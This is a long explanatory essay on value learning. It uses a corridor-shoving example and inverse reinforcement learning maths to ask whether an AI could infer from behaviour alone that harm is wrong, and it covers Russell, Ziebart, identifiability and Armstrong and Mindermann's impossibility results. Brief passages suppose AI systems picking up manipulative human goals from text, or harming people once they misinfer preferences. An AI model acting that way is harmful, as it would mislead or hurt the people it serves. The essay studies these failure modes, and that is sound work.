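# Can an AI learn from human behaviour alone that harming people is wrong?

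## The question, and the terms needed to answer it

Value learning is a branch of artificial intelligence research in which a system uses evidence about people, mostly their behaviour, to estimate what they want, instead of receiving a finished list of goals from a programmer. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, did much to shape the approach. Russell argues that people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly, and that a capable machine pursuing a badly stated objective could do enormous damage. His usual example is King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then starved. On this view, a machine that kept learning what people want by watching them would be safer than one that took a fixed goal literally.

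Could a machine work out from a record of human behaviour alone that harming people is wrong, and what would it have to assume to do so? The record includes the thief as well as the person who hands in a lost wallet, and nothing in it marks either of them as wrong. This problem is harder than the obvious objection that people lie, steal and kill, so a machine that learns from them will presumably learn to do the same. It would remain even if the machine never copied anyone.

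### Russell's reply to the copying objection

Russell set out three principles for machines in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) and restates them in the essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*:

1. The machine has a single objective, which is to realise human preferences as fully as it can.
2. It begins without knowing for certain what people prefer.
3. "The ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behaviour."

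A machine built this way has no objectives besides ours, so it has no interest in its own survival. Its uncertainty also gives it a reason to let people switch it off, because their attempt to do so is evidence that it was about to do something unwanted. The copying objection concerns the claim about behaviour.

Russell had already answered that objection in a TED talk, *3 principles for creating safer AI* (2017). He imagined a listener who raids the fridge at night and does not want a robot that does the same. Russell said the robot would understand the motive rather than copy the behaviour, and might help the person resist it. His more serious example was a passport official who takes bribes to feed a family and send the children to school. He said a robot that understood this would help the official send the children to school rather than start stealing itself.

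The step from the bribe to the school is an ordinary piece of reasoning about motives, and the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives a formula that fits it. The value a person places on an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of Impact(o, x) over every further outcome x that o affects.

Here r(o) is what the outcome is worth to the person for its own sake, and Impact(o, x) is how much o changes the expected value of x, as the person understands the world. In de Font-Reaulx's example, a woman called Miriam gets a flu shot. She doesn't value being vaccinated for its own sake, so r is zero, and all the value comes from her lower chance of catching flu. An observer who reasons backwards from her choice can conclude, without being told, that she wants to avoid flu. The official's bribe is also worth nothing to him for its own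 sake, so a helper who can get the children to school some other way can leave it out.

This works as long as the harmful act is a means to something else. But some people hurt others because they enjoy it, and for them r is positive for the harm itself. A machine that traces their motive will find a preference for cruelty, and if its only objective is to satisfy preferences, it will count that as one to satisfy. Russell's reply is that the machine should learn what people want rather than copy what they do. That removes the evil only if people's wants are better than their actions, and wants include greed and malice. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) raised this difficulty first for robots that serve evil owners, and then more broadly: "What if we all are kind of bad?" Russell told the magazine his gut feeling was that programmers could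 give harmful preferences less weight, but somebody would first have to decide which ones are harmful. In his own essay he lists the preferences of evil individuals among the problems still open.

### Policies and rewards

The reply to the copying objection depends on a technical distinction. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, that an agent takes in each situation. A reward function is a numerical score for situations and actions that stands for what the agent wants. (Engineers often work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed.)

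A stock-keeping problem in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) shows how a policy relates to the costs behind it. A shop has room for two items, and in each period customers ask for none, one or two. Each item ordered costs one unit, and any mismatch between stock and demand costs the square of the gap. The cheapest policy over three periods is to order one item when the shelf is empty and nothing otherwise. This policy follows from the costs but does not include them.

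Now suppose a machine watches the shopkeeper. The shopkeeper is the demonstrator, and each recorded stretch of ordering is a demonstration. Imitation learning trains the machine to act as the demonstrator acts, so it ends up with the habit. Inverse reinforcement learning, or IRL, runs the calculation the other way and looks for costs that would make the habit sensible. The difference shows when circumstances change. If customers stop asking for the product altogether, the copied habit still orders an item whenever the shelf is empty, while a machine that has recovered the costs can work out that it should now order nothing. Andrew Ng and Russell gave a related reason in an early paper on IRL in 2000, which *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes: a reward function is often a much more economical description of behaviour than a policy. (Usage varies. The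 survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) classes IRL as a branch of imitation learning. The narrower sense, in which an imitator makes no estimate of what anyone wants, is the one that matters for the copying objection.)

The objection is correct about imitation in that narrow sense. A system that faithfully imitates a population of thieves will steal. Developers begin training large language models, the systems behind chatbots, by imitation. In written evidence published as *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), Russell pointed out that every word a person writes is a decision, and that these models learn to reproduce such decisions. Writers have goals, such as persuading a reader, winning office or talking someone into marriage. He thought it reasonable to expect the models to pick up similar goals, which a turn in the conversation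 might activate. He had told CNN (2023) much the same a few months earlier. Russell therefore comes close to accepting the copying objection for the models that companies have built, although he rejects it for the machines he proposes.

How harmful an AI that copies people would be is a separate question. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject a series of arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans would threaten humanity with extinction. They may well be right, but an imitator of ordinary people could still do the harm that those people do.

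### The corridor

The rest of the argument uses a small example. A person hurrying down a corridor finds a bystander in the way, and can either wait for the bystander to move or shove past. Shoving saves time worth 2 units. It also hurts the bystander, which counts against shoving with a weight w that the observer does not know. Waiting has a reward of 0, and shoving has a reward of 2 − w. The observer watches a great many people in this situation and finds that 5% of them shove.

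An imitator doesn't need to estimate w, because it only copies the behaviour and shoves 5% of the time. A machine that uses IRL has to find a value of w that explains the 5%, and more than one explanation fits. Everyone might care about the bystander but lapse one time in twenty. Or nineteen people in twenty might care and never lapse, while the twentieth doesn't care at all, or likes shoving people, which would make that person's w negative. To choose between these explanations, someone has to supply an assumption about how people's wants lead to their actions, and Russell and the researcher Stuart Armstrong disagree about how much of a problem this is.

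The set-up also assumes that the machine already has a feature for harm. A feature is a property of a situation that the reward function can refer to. The simulated robot near a rug in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) has a reward function with three features: keeping off the rug, not getting dirty, and reaching the goal. The corridor has two, time saved and a person hurt, and the designer chose both. A machine with only the first would have no w to estimate. It would observe 95% of people passing up the chance to save time for no reason it could represent, and it might infer that they were slow.

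### What it could mean to learn that harm is wrong

The phrase covers at least three different achievements, and a machine could manage one without the others.

- Predicting condemnation: the machine can forecast that people will object to the shove.
- Inferring disvalue: the machine concludes that people count harm as a bad thing, so that w is above zero.
- Being moved: when the machine itself has a corridor to get down, it does not shove.

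Predicting that people will disapprove of harm is the least demanding sense of learning that it is wrong. A good swindler predicts disapproval very accurately and uses the prediction to avoid getting caught. *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, compares a language model to an actress who learns to predict each of the drunks in a particular bar, and argues that it would be foolish to expect her to become drunk in the process. This is hard to reconcile with Russell's expectation that a system trained on human text will acquire human-like goals. Both are arguments from analogy, and only evidence about actual models can decide between them.

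*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, distinguishes inferring a value from being moved by it. A robot that watches people in the morning can infer that they want coffee, but nobody wants the robot to want coffee. The paper proposes fixing the robot's objective in advance as the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be, and letting the robot learn the details by observation. The robot's motive then comes from its engineers, and it learns only the content from watching people. It avoids harm only to the extent that it has inferred that people disvalue harm. If it became confident that w was zero, nothing else in its objective would stop it from shoving.

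Even a machine that managed all of this might not know that harm is wrong in a moral philosopher's sense. Russell told the TED audience that by "values" he meant only whatever people would prefer their lives to be like. Whether facts about people's preferences can establish what is wrong is a separate question.

### What counts as behaviour

The answer also depends on what counts as behaviour, and so on what the machine can observe. In the narrowest sense, behaviour means physical acts, as a silent camera would record them. In the corridor, the machine would see only people shoving or waiting. A broader sense adds other people's reactions, such as the bystander's cry, a companion's rebuke, or the guard throwing the shover out. The broadest sense includes everything people say and write, such as the sign forbidding pushing and the angry letter written after the shove.

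Russell uses the broadest definition of human behaviour, "everything humans do and have done in the past" (Future of Life Institute, *AI Alignment Podcast*, 2019). He includes everything ever written down, every film and every television broadcast. He sees this as reason for optimism, since so much writing is about people doing things and other people getting upset.

Jeon and colleagues offer a way to treat such different material alike. They model each piece of behaviour as a choice from a set of options, made more or less in line with what the person wants. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so the robot can learn from that choice. Shoes lined up by the door are evidence that somebody thought tidiness worth the effort. Speech takes an extra step, because a sentence such as "Do not go over the water" has no reward of its own. The robot has to work out which routes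 would comply, and then infer why the speaker chose that sentence over others.

Jeon and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the method, which is that the machine usually has to guess what options a person had. If a crowd was pressing from behind, the person who knocked into the bystander may have been unable to wait, and a machine that assumes they could have waited will mistake an accident for indifference. Most of Jeon and colleagues' examples also involve people reacting to a robot, whereas a machine in the corridor would be watching people react to one another. It would have to work out whether the companion's rebuke was about the harm, the noise or the embarrassment.

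Learning from words has its own difficulties. People seldom mean exactly what they say. One of Russell's examples is a dinner guest who asks whether you can pass the salt. When the TED host asked about machines that read literature, Russell also replied that books are heavily biased evidence because they focus on kings, princes and elite white men.

On the broadest reading, human behaviour includes what people say and write, so the record contains the sentence "it is wrong to hurt people" many times. It also contains calls for revenge, manuals of torture and speeches in praise of conquest. An AI that learns from all of it still needs some reason to treat that sentence as a guide and the rest as evidence of what people are capable of.

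## How a reward is inferred from behaviour

The simplest record to learn from is the silent camera's footage, which shows only who shoved and who waited. IRL can estimate w, the weight on hurting the bystander, from this footage only after someone supplies four things.

1. A world model lists the situations a person can be in, the actions open to them, and the probability that each action leads to each later situation. It also includes a discount factor, gamma, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for every step it lies in the future.
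2. A set of candidate rewards limits the search. Each candidate is usually a weighted sum of features, so the machine only has to find the weights. In the corridor the candidates differ only in w.
3. A choice model gives the probability of each action for a person with a given reward. The usual one treats people as Boltzmann-rational: they choose an action with probability proportional to exp(beta × Q), where Q is the value of the action and beta, the rationality parameter, sets how reliably they pick the better one.
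4. A fitting procedure picks the candidate under which the choice model best reproduces the recorded behaviour.

The value Q is an action's immediate reward plus gamma times the value of the situation it leads to. An unpaid internship may have a low reward but a high Q. In the corridor, as described so far, nothing follows the choice, so Q equals the reward.

The world model should represent what the demonstrator believes. De Font-Reaulx imagines a shopper, Ben, who takes a can of anchovies off the shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the can. Most methods avoid this difficulty by assuming that people's beliefs about consequences match the real probabilities, an assumption economists call rational expectations. If someone shoves a bystander, wrongly believing that the bystander is braced, these methods will therefore treat that person as having known that the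 bystander would fall.

### From perfect choosers to noisy ones

Ng and Russell introduced the problem formally in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They assumed that the demonstrator always takes the best available action, and asked which reward functions would make the observed policy optimal. Far too many do, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy equally good. In the corridor, if the observer sets aside the few who shove, any w above 2 makes waiting the best choice. If the observer counts them and everyone has the same reward, only w = 2 fits, because people who always choose the best action would do both only if waiting and shoving were equally good. Neither answer is a sensible interpretation of people who wait nineteen times out of twenty. Ng and Russell suggested preferring rewards that make the observed policy better than the alternatives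 by as wide a margin as possible. Used alone, that rule would set w to the highest value the programmer allowed.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a learner that searches for a policy whose feature counts match the demonstrator's. A feature count is the total of some feature along a path, such as miles of motorway or people hurt. If the demonstrator's reward is a weighted sum of those features, equal counts give equal reward whatever the weights are. The learner then performs about as well as the demonstrator, although it may never recover the demonstrator's reward.

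Matching feature counts is enough for a robot that only has to copy a skill. Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separates that use of IRL from trying to find out what a person really wants, where a wrong reward is a failure even if the behaviour matches. The question about harm is about what people want, so matching feature counts may not answer it.

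Many policies can also share the same feature counts. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose among them by taking the most spread-out distribution over paths that still matches the observed counts. Such a distribution contains no preference that the counts do not require. It has the form

P(path) = exp(theta · f(path)) / Z

where f(path) is the list of feature counts along the path, theta is the list of weights, and Z is a sum over all possible paths that makes the probabilities add up to one. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and the probability of a path rises exponentially with its reward. The learner then looks for the weights that make the recorded paths most probable, by maximising

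L(theta) = sum of log P(path) over the recorded paths.

The slope of this function, averaged over the recorded paths, tells the learner which way to move each weight:

gradient = observed feature counts − feature counts the model expects.

If people hurt fewer bystanders than the model predicts, the algorithm lowers the weight on hurting bystanders. It stops adjusting when the predicted counts match the observed ones. To calculate the predicted counts for a traveller choosing a route, the algorithm works backwards from the destination to find the probability of each turn, then forwards from the start to find how often the traveller would use each road.

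Ziebart and colleagues tried this on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS units recorded over 100,000 miles of driving in twelve weeks. On average, their model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72% for a model that picked the fastest route. The weights can be converted into seconds, and the drivers behaved as if every extra stretch of road carried a 1.4-second penalty on top of its other penalties.

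When outcomes depend on luck, the 2008 formula overstates people's willingness to gamble, because it assigns higher probability to high-reward paths even where chance, not the traveller, determines the path. Ziebart and colleagues later corrected this by counting only the randomness in people's choices. The correction matters for harm because much harm comes from taking risks with other people.

### The corridor worked through

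A single choice between two actions reduces the formula to

P(shove) = 1 / (1 + exp(−beta × (2 − w))).

With beta set to 1, the search starts at w = 0, as if nobody minded hurting the bystander. The model then predicts that 88% of people will shove. Only 5% do, so the gradient on the harm feature is 0.05 − 0.88 = −0.83, and a full step in that direction raises w to 0.83. The model now predicts that 76% will shove, still far too many, and w keeps rising until the predicted share reaches 5%. That happens when 2 − w = log(0.05/0.95) = −2.94, so w = 4.94.

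The Bayesian version, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, assigns a probability to every candidate w instead of choosing one. The observer gives each w a prior probability and multiplies it by the probability of the record under that w. A record of only twenty people, one of whom shoved, leaves a wide range of values plausible, since a w of 4 makes that record 57% as probable as 4.94 does, and a w of 6 makes it 68% as probable. With two thousand people and a hundred shoves, both ratios fall below one in a million billion, and the prior hardly matters unless it rules something out altogether. If the prior gives no probability to negative values of w, the machine's conclusion that nobody enjoys hurting people comes from the programmer rather than from the record.

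The number 4.94 is the weight on hurting the bystander, in units of time. It is about two and a half times the time saved, and the net loss of 2.94 corresponds to odds of 19 to 1 against shoving. The model also predicts that half of people would shove if it saved 4.94 units, and more than 99% would if it saved 10. A large enough gain can always outweigh a harm represented this way, so the weight cannot express a prohibition.

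A positive w is weaker evidence of decency than it sounds. Indifferent people would shove 88% of the time, so any lower rate gives a w above zero. If four out of five people in a crowd shoved, w would be 0.61, and the machine would infer that the crowd slightly disvalues harm. Because w is one number for the whole crowd, it also hides any differences between the people in it.

### The same model in economics

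Economists have studied the same inference since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. They infer preferences to predict behaviour under conditions that nobody has observed. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had varied so little that economists could not predict the effect of a cut from past sales, so they estimated car owners' preferences and calculated how owners would respond.

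The two fields explain randomness differently. In the economists' model, each option carries a private bonus or penalty that the person can see and the observer cannot. The people who shoved had reasons that day, such as a train to catch, worth more than 2.94, and they all chose the best option given those reasons. In maximum-entropy IRL, people like to vary their behaviour. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that when the private terms follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the two models give identical choice probabilities, so no record of behaviour can distinguish them. Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian version treats the same scatter as error. In a single choice like the corridor, all three produce the same 5%. The fitted w is therefore 4.94 whether a shove is a justified exception, deliberate variation or a mistake.

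### What unlimited data leave undecided

Suppose now that the choice model is exactly right and the observer can watch for ever. The question of identifiability is whether only one reward function would then fit. Taking logarithms of the choice probabilities gives

log(P(a)/P(b)) = beta × (Q(a) − Q(b)).

Behaviour therefore fixes only differences between action values. In the corridor, two rewards, one for shoving and one for waiting, must be inferred from one observed frequency. The estimate of w = 4.94 assumed that waiting has a reward of 0. If people find standing still restful and it has a reward of c, the same 5% gives w = 4.94 − c. If c is 3, w falls to 1.94, meaning that people mind hurting the bystander much less. If c is 5, w is slightly negative, meaning that people slightly like hurting others but like standing still more.

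Scale causes a similar problem. Multiplying every reward by ten and dividing beta by ten leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so we cannot tell from the data whether people have strong preferences and pursue them carelessly or have weak ones and pursue them carefully. Fixing the time saved at 2 units sets the scale of the rewards, but w still depends on beta. With a beta of 2, w would have been 3.47.

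A good fit also doesn't show that the reward is right. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that setting each action's reward to the logarithm of how often people take it always gives a perfect fit. In the corridor this gives shoving −3.00 and waiting −0.05, which differ by the required 2.94. The method works for any population that sometimes takes every action, however kind or cruel, and it only restates what they did. The resulting reward is good enough for comparing two policies in the same world, because it ranks them exactly as the true reward would. It fails when the world changes or when someone wants to interpret the reward itself, as they must to learn whether people disvalue harm.

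Once choices have consequences, rewards can also move through time. Pick any number Phi for each situation, and change the rewards to

new reward = old reward + Phi(current situation) − gamma × expected Phi(next situation).

The additions cancel along any sequence of events, except for an amount fixed by the starting point, so they don't change behaviour. Researchers call this kind of change reshaping. According to Kang, when the world model and gamma are fixed, two reward functions produce the same behaviour in this model if and only if they differ by a reshaping.

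Suppose the corridor example continues for one more moment, in which a person who has shoved a bystander walks on with the injured bystander in view, and the discount factor gamma is 0.9. One reward function, the act reward, puts the whole penalty on shoving, while another, the aftermath reward, puts it on seeing the injured bystander.

| | Act reward | Aftermath reward |
|---|---|---|
| Shoving | −2.94 | 2 |
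| Waiting | 0 | 0 |
| Next moment, hurt bystander in view | 0 | −5.49 |
| Value of shoving, Q | −2.94 | 2 − 0.9 × 5.49 = −2.94 |
| Share who shove | 5% | 5% |
| Share who shove if a door shuts behind them at once | 5% | 88% |

People who object to shoving and people who object only to seeing the result behave the same way in the original corridor, so observing them there can't distinguish the two. If a door at the end kept the shover from ever seeing the bystander again, only a reward that penalises shoving itself would still predict that people avoid it. A machine that had learned to penalise only the sight of the result would not penalise harm that happens out of sight.

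### Ways to restore a unique answer

The economists' standard solution is to specify the reward of one action in each situation, called the anchor action. John Rust's 1987 study of when to replace bus engines used replacement as its anchor, because the cost of a new engine was part of the model and did not have to be inferred from the mechanics' behaviour. Once the anchor's reward is set in every situation, and gamma, beta and the consequences of each action are known, the choice probabilities determine every other reward. Other normalisations also work. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* shows that it is enough to fix the average reward over actions in each situation. In medicine, that average could come from past results under standard care.

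Researchers disagree about how much such a choice assumes. Kang calls the anchor "a *normalization*, not a restriction", because it does not limit which preferences the model can express. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls the assumption far from innocuous, because a wrong anchor gives wrong rewards and possibly wrong predictions even though the model still fits perfectly. This warning matters more for harm. Setting the reward for walking on past the hurt bystander to 0 selects the act reward in the table. If people do mind seeing the hurt bystander, the machine will wrongly predict what they do when there is a door.

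Machine-learning researchers have tried to learn the division between reward and reshaping from data. Adversarial IRL trains a classifier to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from the learner's, and builds the classifier's score from a reward part and a reshaping part. In one test, a simulated four-legged ant lost the use of two legs. A learner that had only imitated good walking failed completely, while one trained with adversarial IRL learned a new way to crawl. But Kang shows that the method recovers the true reward only under strict conditions, including that the outcome of every action is certain and that reward depends only on the situation, not on the action. Under that last condition, the reward can count a person's injury against an outcome, but it cannot count the act of injuring them unless the description of the situation records who did what.

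Observing people in more than one environment is a better remedy because it adds evidence. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in 2021 that behaviour in two environments with the same reward but sufficiently different consequences determines the reward up to a constant. The door provides a second environment of this kind. If 5% of people still shove when the door shuts behind them, the act reward is right, and if 88% do, the aftermath reward is right.

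In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose the environments in which it sees demonstrations. It first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward, then picks those where demonstrations would most reduce its remaining uncertainty. In their experiments, it learned an equally transferable reward from as few as a fifth of the demonstrations that other methods needed. They assume that the learner already has the right features and knows beta, and that the demonstrator's reward stays the same throughout, whereas people may want different things in a war and in an office. They can also vary the environment easily, for example by changing the friction on an object that a robot handles, but an observer of human violence has only the variation found in history.

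Some useful comparisons are easy to find, though. Suppose the same people sometimes meet a cardboard cut-out in the corridor, and pushing past it saves the same 2 units. If 88% push past the cut-out and 5% push past a person, standing still has no special attraction, and the whole 4.94 comes from whatever distinguishes a person from cardboard. If only 27% push past the cut-out, then c, the attraction of standing still, is 3, and w, the part specific to people, is 1.94. This is the most favourable case for learning about harm from behaviour, because the two rates show how much more people avoid pushing a person than an object, without any need to fix the value of waiting in advance. The result still depends on the choice model and on the machine's ability to tell people from cardboard.

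### A machine with no feature for harm

A machine that models people's choices using only the time saved has one weight to fit. That weight has to be −1.47 per unit to predict that only 5% of people shove, as if people disliked saving time.

More data does not help. Suppose the machine sees equal numbers of encounters with cut-outs, where 88% push past, and with people, where 5% do. Pushing past saves 2 units of time in both cases, so the machine must give both the same probability. Its best prediction is 47% for each, which gives time a weight of −0.07. After a million encounters, its estimate that people hardly care about time either way will be very precise, but its predictions for both corridors will be badly wrong. A programmer who checked might notice the error, but the machine cannot correct it by adjusting its weights, because the gradient compares feature counts only for features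 on the list. Villin and colleagues describe a related limit, in which some directions of the reward have no effect on behaviour in a given environment, so no number of demonstrations there will reveal them. Here the harm does affect people's behaviour, but the machine has no weight that could record it.

Real feature lists have gaps. Ziebart and colleagues assume that taxi drivers trade time against factors such as safety, stress and fuel, but their 22 features describe only road type, speed, lanes and turns. If a driver avoided a street because children played there, the model could only represent this as a dislike of slow or narrow roads. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* that a flexible reward can absorb the effects of things a travel model leaves out, such as congestion or routes that were never available. The fitted preferences then partly reflect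 these omissions.

A neural network can build its own features from raw data. Researchers at Google fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. Such a network might well learn that people avoid knocking others over if its input shows people falling, but it could not detect a humiliation that left no trace on the video, or an injury that appeared a week later in another town.

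A more flexible reward also brings back the problem of the logarithm. If the reward can assign any number to any action, it may assign −3.00 to "shove", which fits the observed choices perfectly but implies nothing about kicking or poisoning. To apply what it learned about shoving to poisoning, the machine has to treat both as the same kind of action. A designer can provide that grouping, or the network may learn it because it makes prediction easier, but the network can fit the choice probabilities in the corridor without it.

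### What a reward function leaves out

De Font-Reaulx objects that even an accurate list of what people want would omit why they want it. In economics, a utility function assigns numbers to a ranking. It can show that Miriam, who got the flu shot, prefers being vaccinated to not being vaccinated and being well to having flu, but not that she values the vaccination as a means to being well. A machine that watched her at the clinic might infer that she values vaccination for itself, and would then predict that she'd want the injection even if flu had died out. De Font-Reaulx concludes that IRL recovers people's all-things-considered preferences, not the more basic rewards from which those preferences arise.

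This is too strong as a claim about all of IRL. The methods described above distinguish an action's reward from its value Q, and a world model in which vaccination prevents flu can represent the connection. De Font-Reaulx accepts that world models provide the basic tools. But behaviour in one environment does not show which outcomes or actions are rewarded. Reshaping can move the reward from being well to being vaccinated, and Miriam would still go to the clinic. It moved the penalty for the shove from the act to the aftermath in the same way.

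The reasons matter most for harms that nobody has had a chance to avoid. De Font-Reaulx has never run away from a scorpion in his bedroom, but anyone can predict that he would not want one there, because it threatens things he is known to care about, such as his health. He suggests that machines should reason in the same way, using a network that records which outcomes people value for the sake of which other outcomes. A machine could then easily infer that people are against an unprecedented catastrophe, even though no one has ever shown this through their behaviour.

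That inference is only as reliable as the reasons at the bottom of the network. In the corridor, w might be 4.94 because people care about the bystander, because they dread a scene, or because a guard is standing at the far end. If they care about the bystander, the machine could infer that they would also object to an untraceable poison, but if the guard is the reason, they might not object.

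## Why behaviour alone does not separate values from irrationality

Every estimate of w so far has depended on a choice model, and the problem is harder for an observer who doesn't know which model is right. When the Go champion Lee Sedol lost to the program AlphaGo, he made losing moves. The sensible explanation is that he wanted to win but couldn't find the winning moves. However, as Russell pointed out on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, anyone who assumed Lee was perfectly rational would have to conclude that he wanted to lose. Reaching the sensible explanation requires judging both Lee's aims and his abilities, and his moves are evidence only about the two combined.

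In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) concluded that an observer cannot work out both an agent's values and its irrationality from behaviour without further assumptions, even with unlimited data and a preference for simple explanations.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is the person's reward function. The planner, p, is the process that turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the person's skill, bias and confusion. If π is the policy that the observer sees, a pair is compatible with it when

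p(R) = π.

To make the task as easy as possible, they assume the observer knows π completely, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. Watching for longer would teach the observer nothing, so it only has to split π into p and R.

Their Theorem 1 is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p gives p(R) = π. The one-line proof is to let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. This planner describes someone who would behave the same way no matter what they wanted. Observing behaviour cannot rule such a person out, because we see only what people do with the wants they have. The second half of the theorem is that any planner able to produce π does so for some reward function.

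Watching people in a second corridor could show whether they disliked the shove or the sight of its result. But no extra corridor can separate their values from their irrationality, because if we don't know their planner, meaning how they turn values into actions, we can assume one that accounts for whatever they do there.

The possible cost to a machine that acts for someone is large. Suppose the machine must choose for a person in the corridor, who values one action at 1 and the other at −1, and it doesn't know which is which. The worst mistake costs 2. If the machine shoves with probability q, its expected loss is 2(1 − q) when the person wants to shove and 2q when the person wants to wait. One of these is always at least 1, so the machine can do no better than toss a coin, and it still risks half the maximum loss. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved the general version in 2017:

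max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R).

The regret, Reg(π, R), is the amount by which the machine's own policy π falls short of the best policy for R. The inequality holds whatever policy the machine picks. Everitt and colleagues studied machines with an unreliable reward signal. Armstrong and Mindermann applied the result to human behaviour by treating it as an unreliable signal of what people want.

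A reviewer for NIPS 2018, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, thought this part added little to Everitt's work and urged Armstrong and Mindermann to emphasise their result about simplicity instead. That was good advice, because if an observer may assume any planner, it's no surprise that any values can fit the behaviour. When many explanations fit, scientists normally prefer the simplest.

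### Why simplicity does not settle it

In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong imagines a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. People prefer relativity because it is simpler, but the choice has no practical effect, since both theories make the same predictions. Two accounts of what a person wants can also predict the same behaviour, but choosing between them matters a great deal, because a machine that serves one set of wants may do the opposite of a machine that serves the other.

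Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. They build three absurd planner-reward pairs from the policy itself.

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about someone who waits in the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns π whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | They want nothing, and wait anyway |
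| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | They want to wait because waiting is what they do |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | They hate waiting, and always do what they hate |

All three pairs in the table reproduce the policy π exactly, and they are close to the simplest pairs that do. Applying the simplest compatible pair's planner to its reward function gives π, and a few more instructions turn π into any of the three pairs. Each is therefore longer than the simplest pair by at most the length of those instructions.

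This proof needs a condition on the programming language, because someone could invent one in which the symbol 0 stands for the correct account of human wants and every other account takes millions of symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such cases by requiring a "reasonable" language, in which the steps of the construction add no more than some small number c to the length of a program. In ordinary languages, steps such as returning π regardless of the input or searching a list for its highest number take a line or two. Armstrong and Mindermann let the reader judge how small c should be, and they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

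Under the same condition, the correct account of what a person wants is about as simple as its exact opposite. Any compatible pair (p, R) can be turned into (−p, −R) by reversing the sign of every reward and replacing the planner with one that treats each reward function as the original planner would treat its negative. The two reversals cancel, so both pairs produce the same policy. Reversing both signs again restores the original pair, so neither pair's shortest description can be more than c longer than the other's.

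Armstrong and Mindermann proved both of these results. They only conjectured (Conjecture 9) that the correct pair is more complex than the absurd ones, so a preference for simplicity might still lead to the right answer. Their arguments for the conjecture are informal. Human irrationality is full of detail, and a correct planner would have to include the size of every effect. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and the same person may change their mind after hearing an argument, so the correct split seems to need information that π doesn't contain. Philosophers and economists have also searched for a simple rule for a very long time without finding one.

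These arguments show that the correct pair is complicated, but π is complicated too, since a human brain produces it. If people work by wanting things and planning how to get them, the shortest program for π might contain the correct planner and reward function. The absurd pairs, which have to contain π, would then be slightly longer than the correct pair, so Occam's razor would favour the correct one. The NIPS reviewer had also called the complexity assumption strong and unjustified, but Armstrong and Mindermann's response persuaded the reviewer.

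In an introduction to Armstrong's post on the same theorem, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah noted that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. It suggests, but does not prove, that the simplicity penalties used in practical machine learning would fail as well. Armstrong and Mindermann did extend the result to measures that also count a program's running time.

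Conjecture 9 may well be false. The result about opposites does not depend on it, and that result matters most for learning about harm.

### The sign flip in the corridor

With beta at 1, a reward of −2.94 for shoving fitted the observed 5%. A reward of +2.94 fits equally well if beta is −1, meaning that people choose higher-reward actions less often. The probability of shoving is then 1 / (1 + exp(2.94)), which is again 5%. People who like shoving but tend to choose the lower-reward action would therefore shove as often as people who dislike it and tend to choose the higher-reward one.

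Simplicity hardly separates the two accounts, because "take the highest" and "take the lowest" are equally short instructions. One account may need an extra minus sign, but which one depends on whether the programmer writes in terms of rewards or costs.

An observer could try to break the tie by insisting on something uncontroversial, such as that people like to save time. This isn't enough. If the time saved stays worth +2, the observed 5% requires beta × (2 − w) = −2.94, so

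w = 2 + 2.94/beta.

A beta of 1 again gives 4.94, while a beta of −1 gives −0.94, which describes people who like both saving time and hurting bystanders but usually fail to do either.

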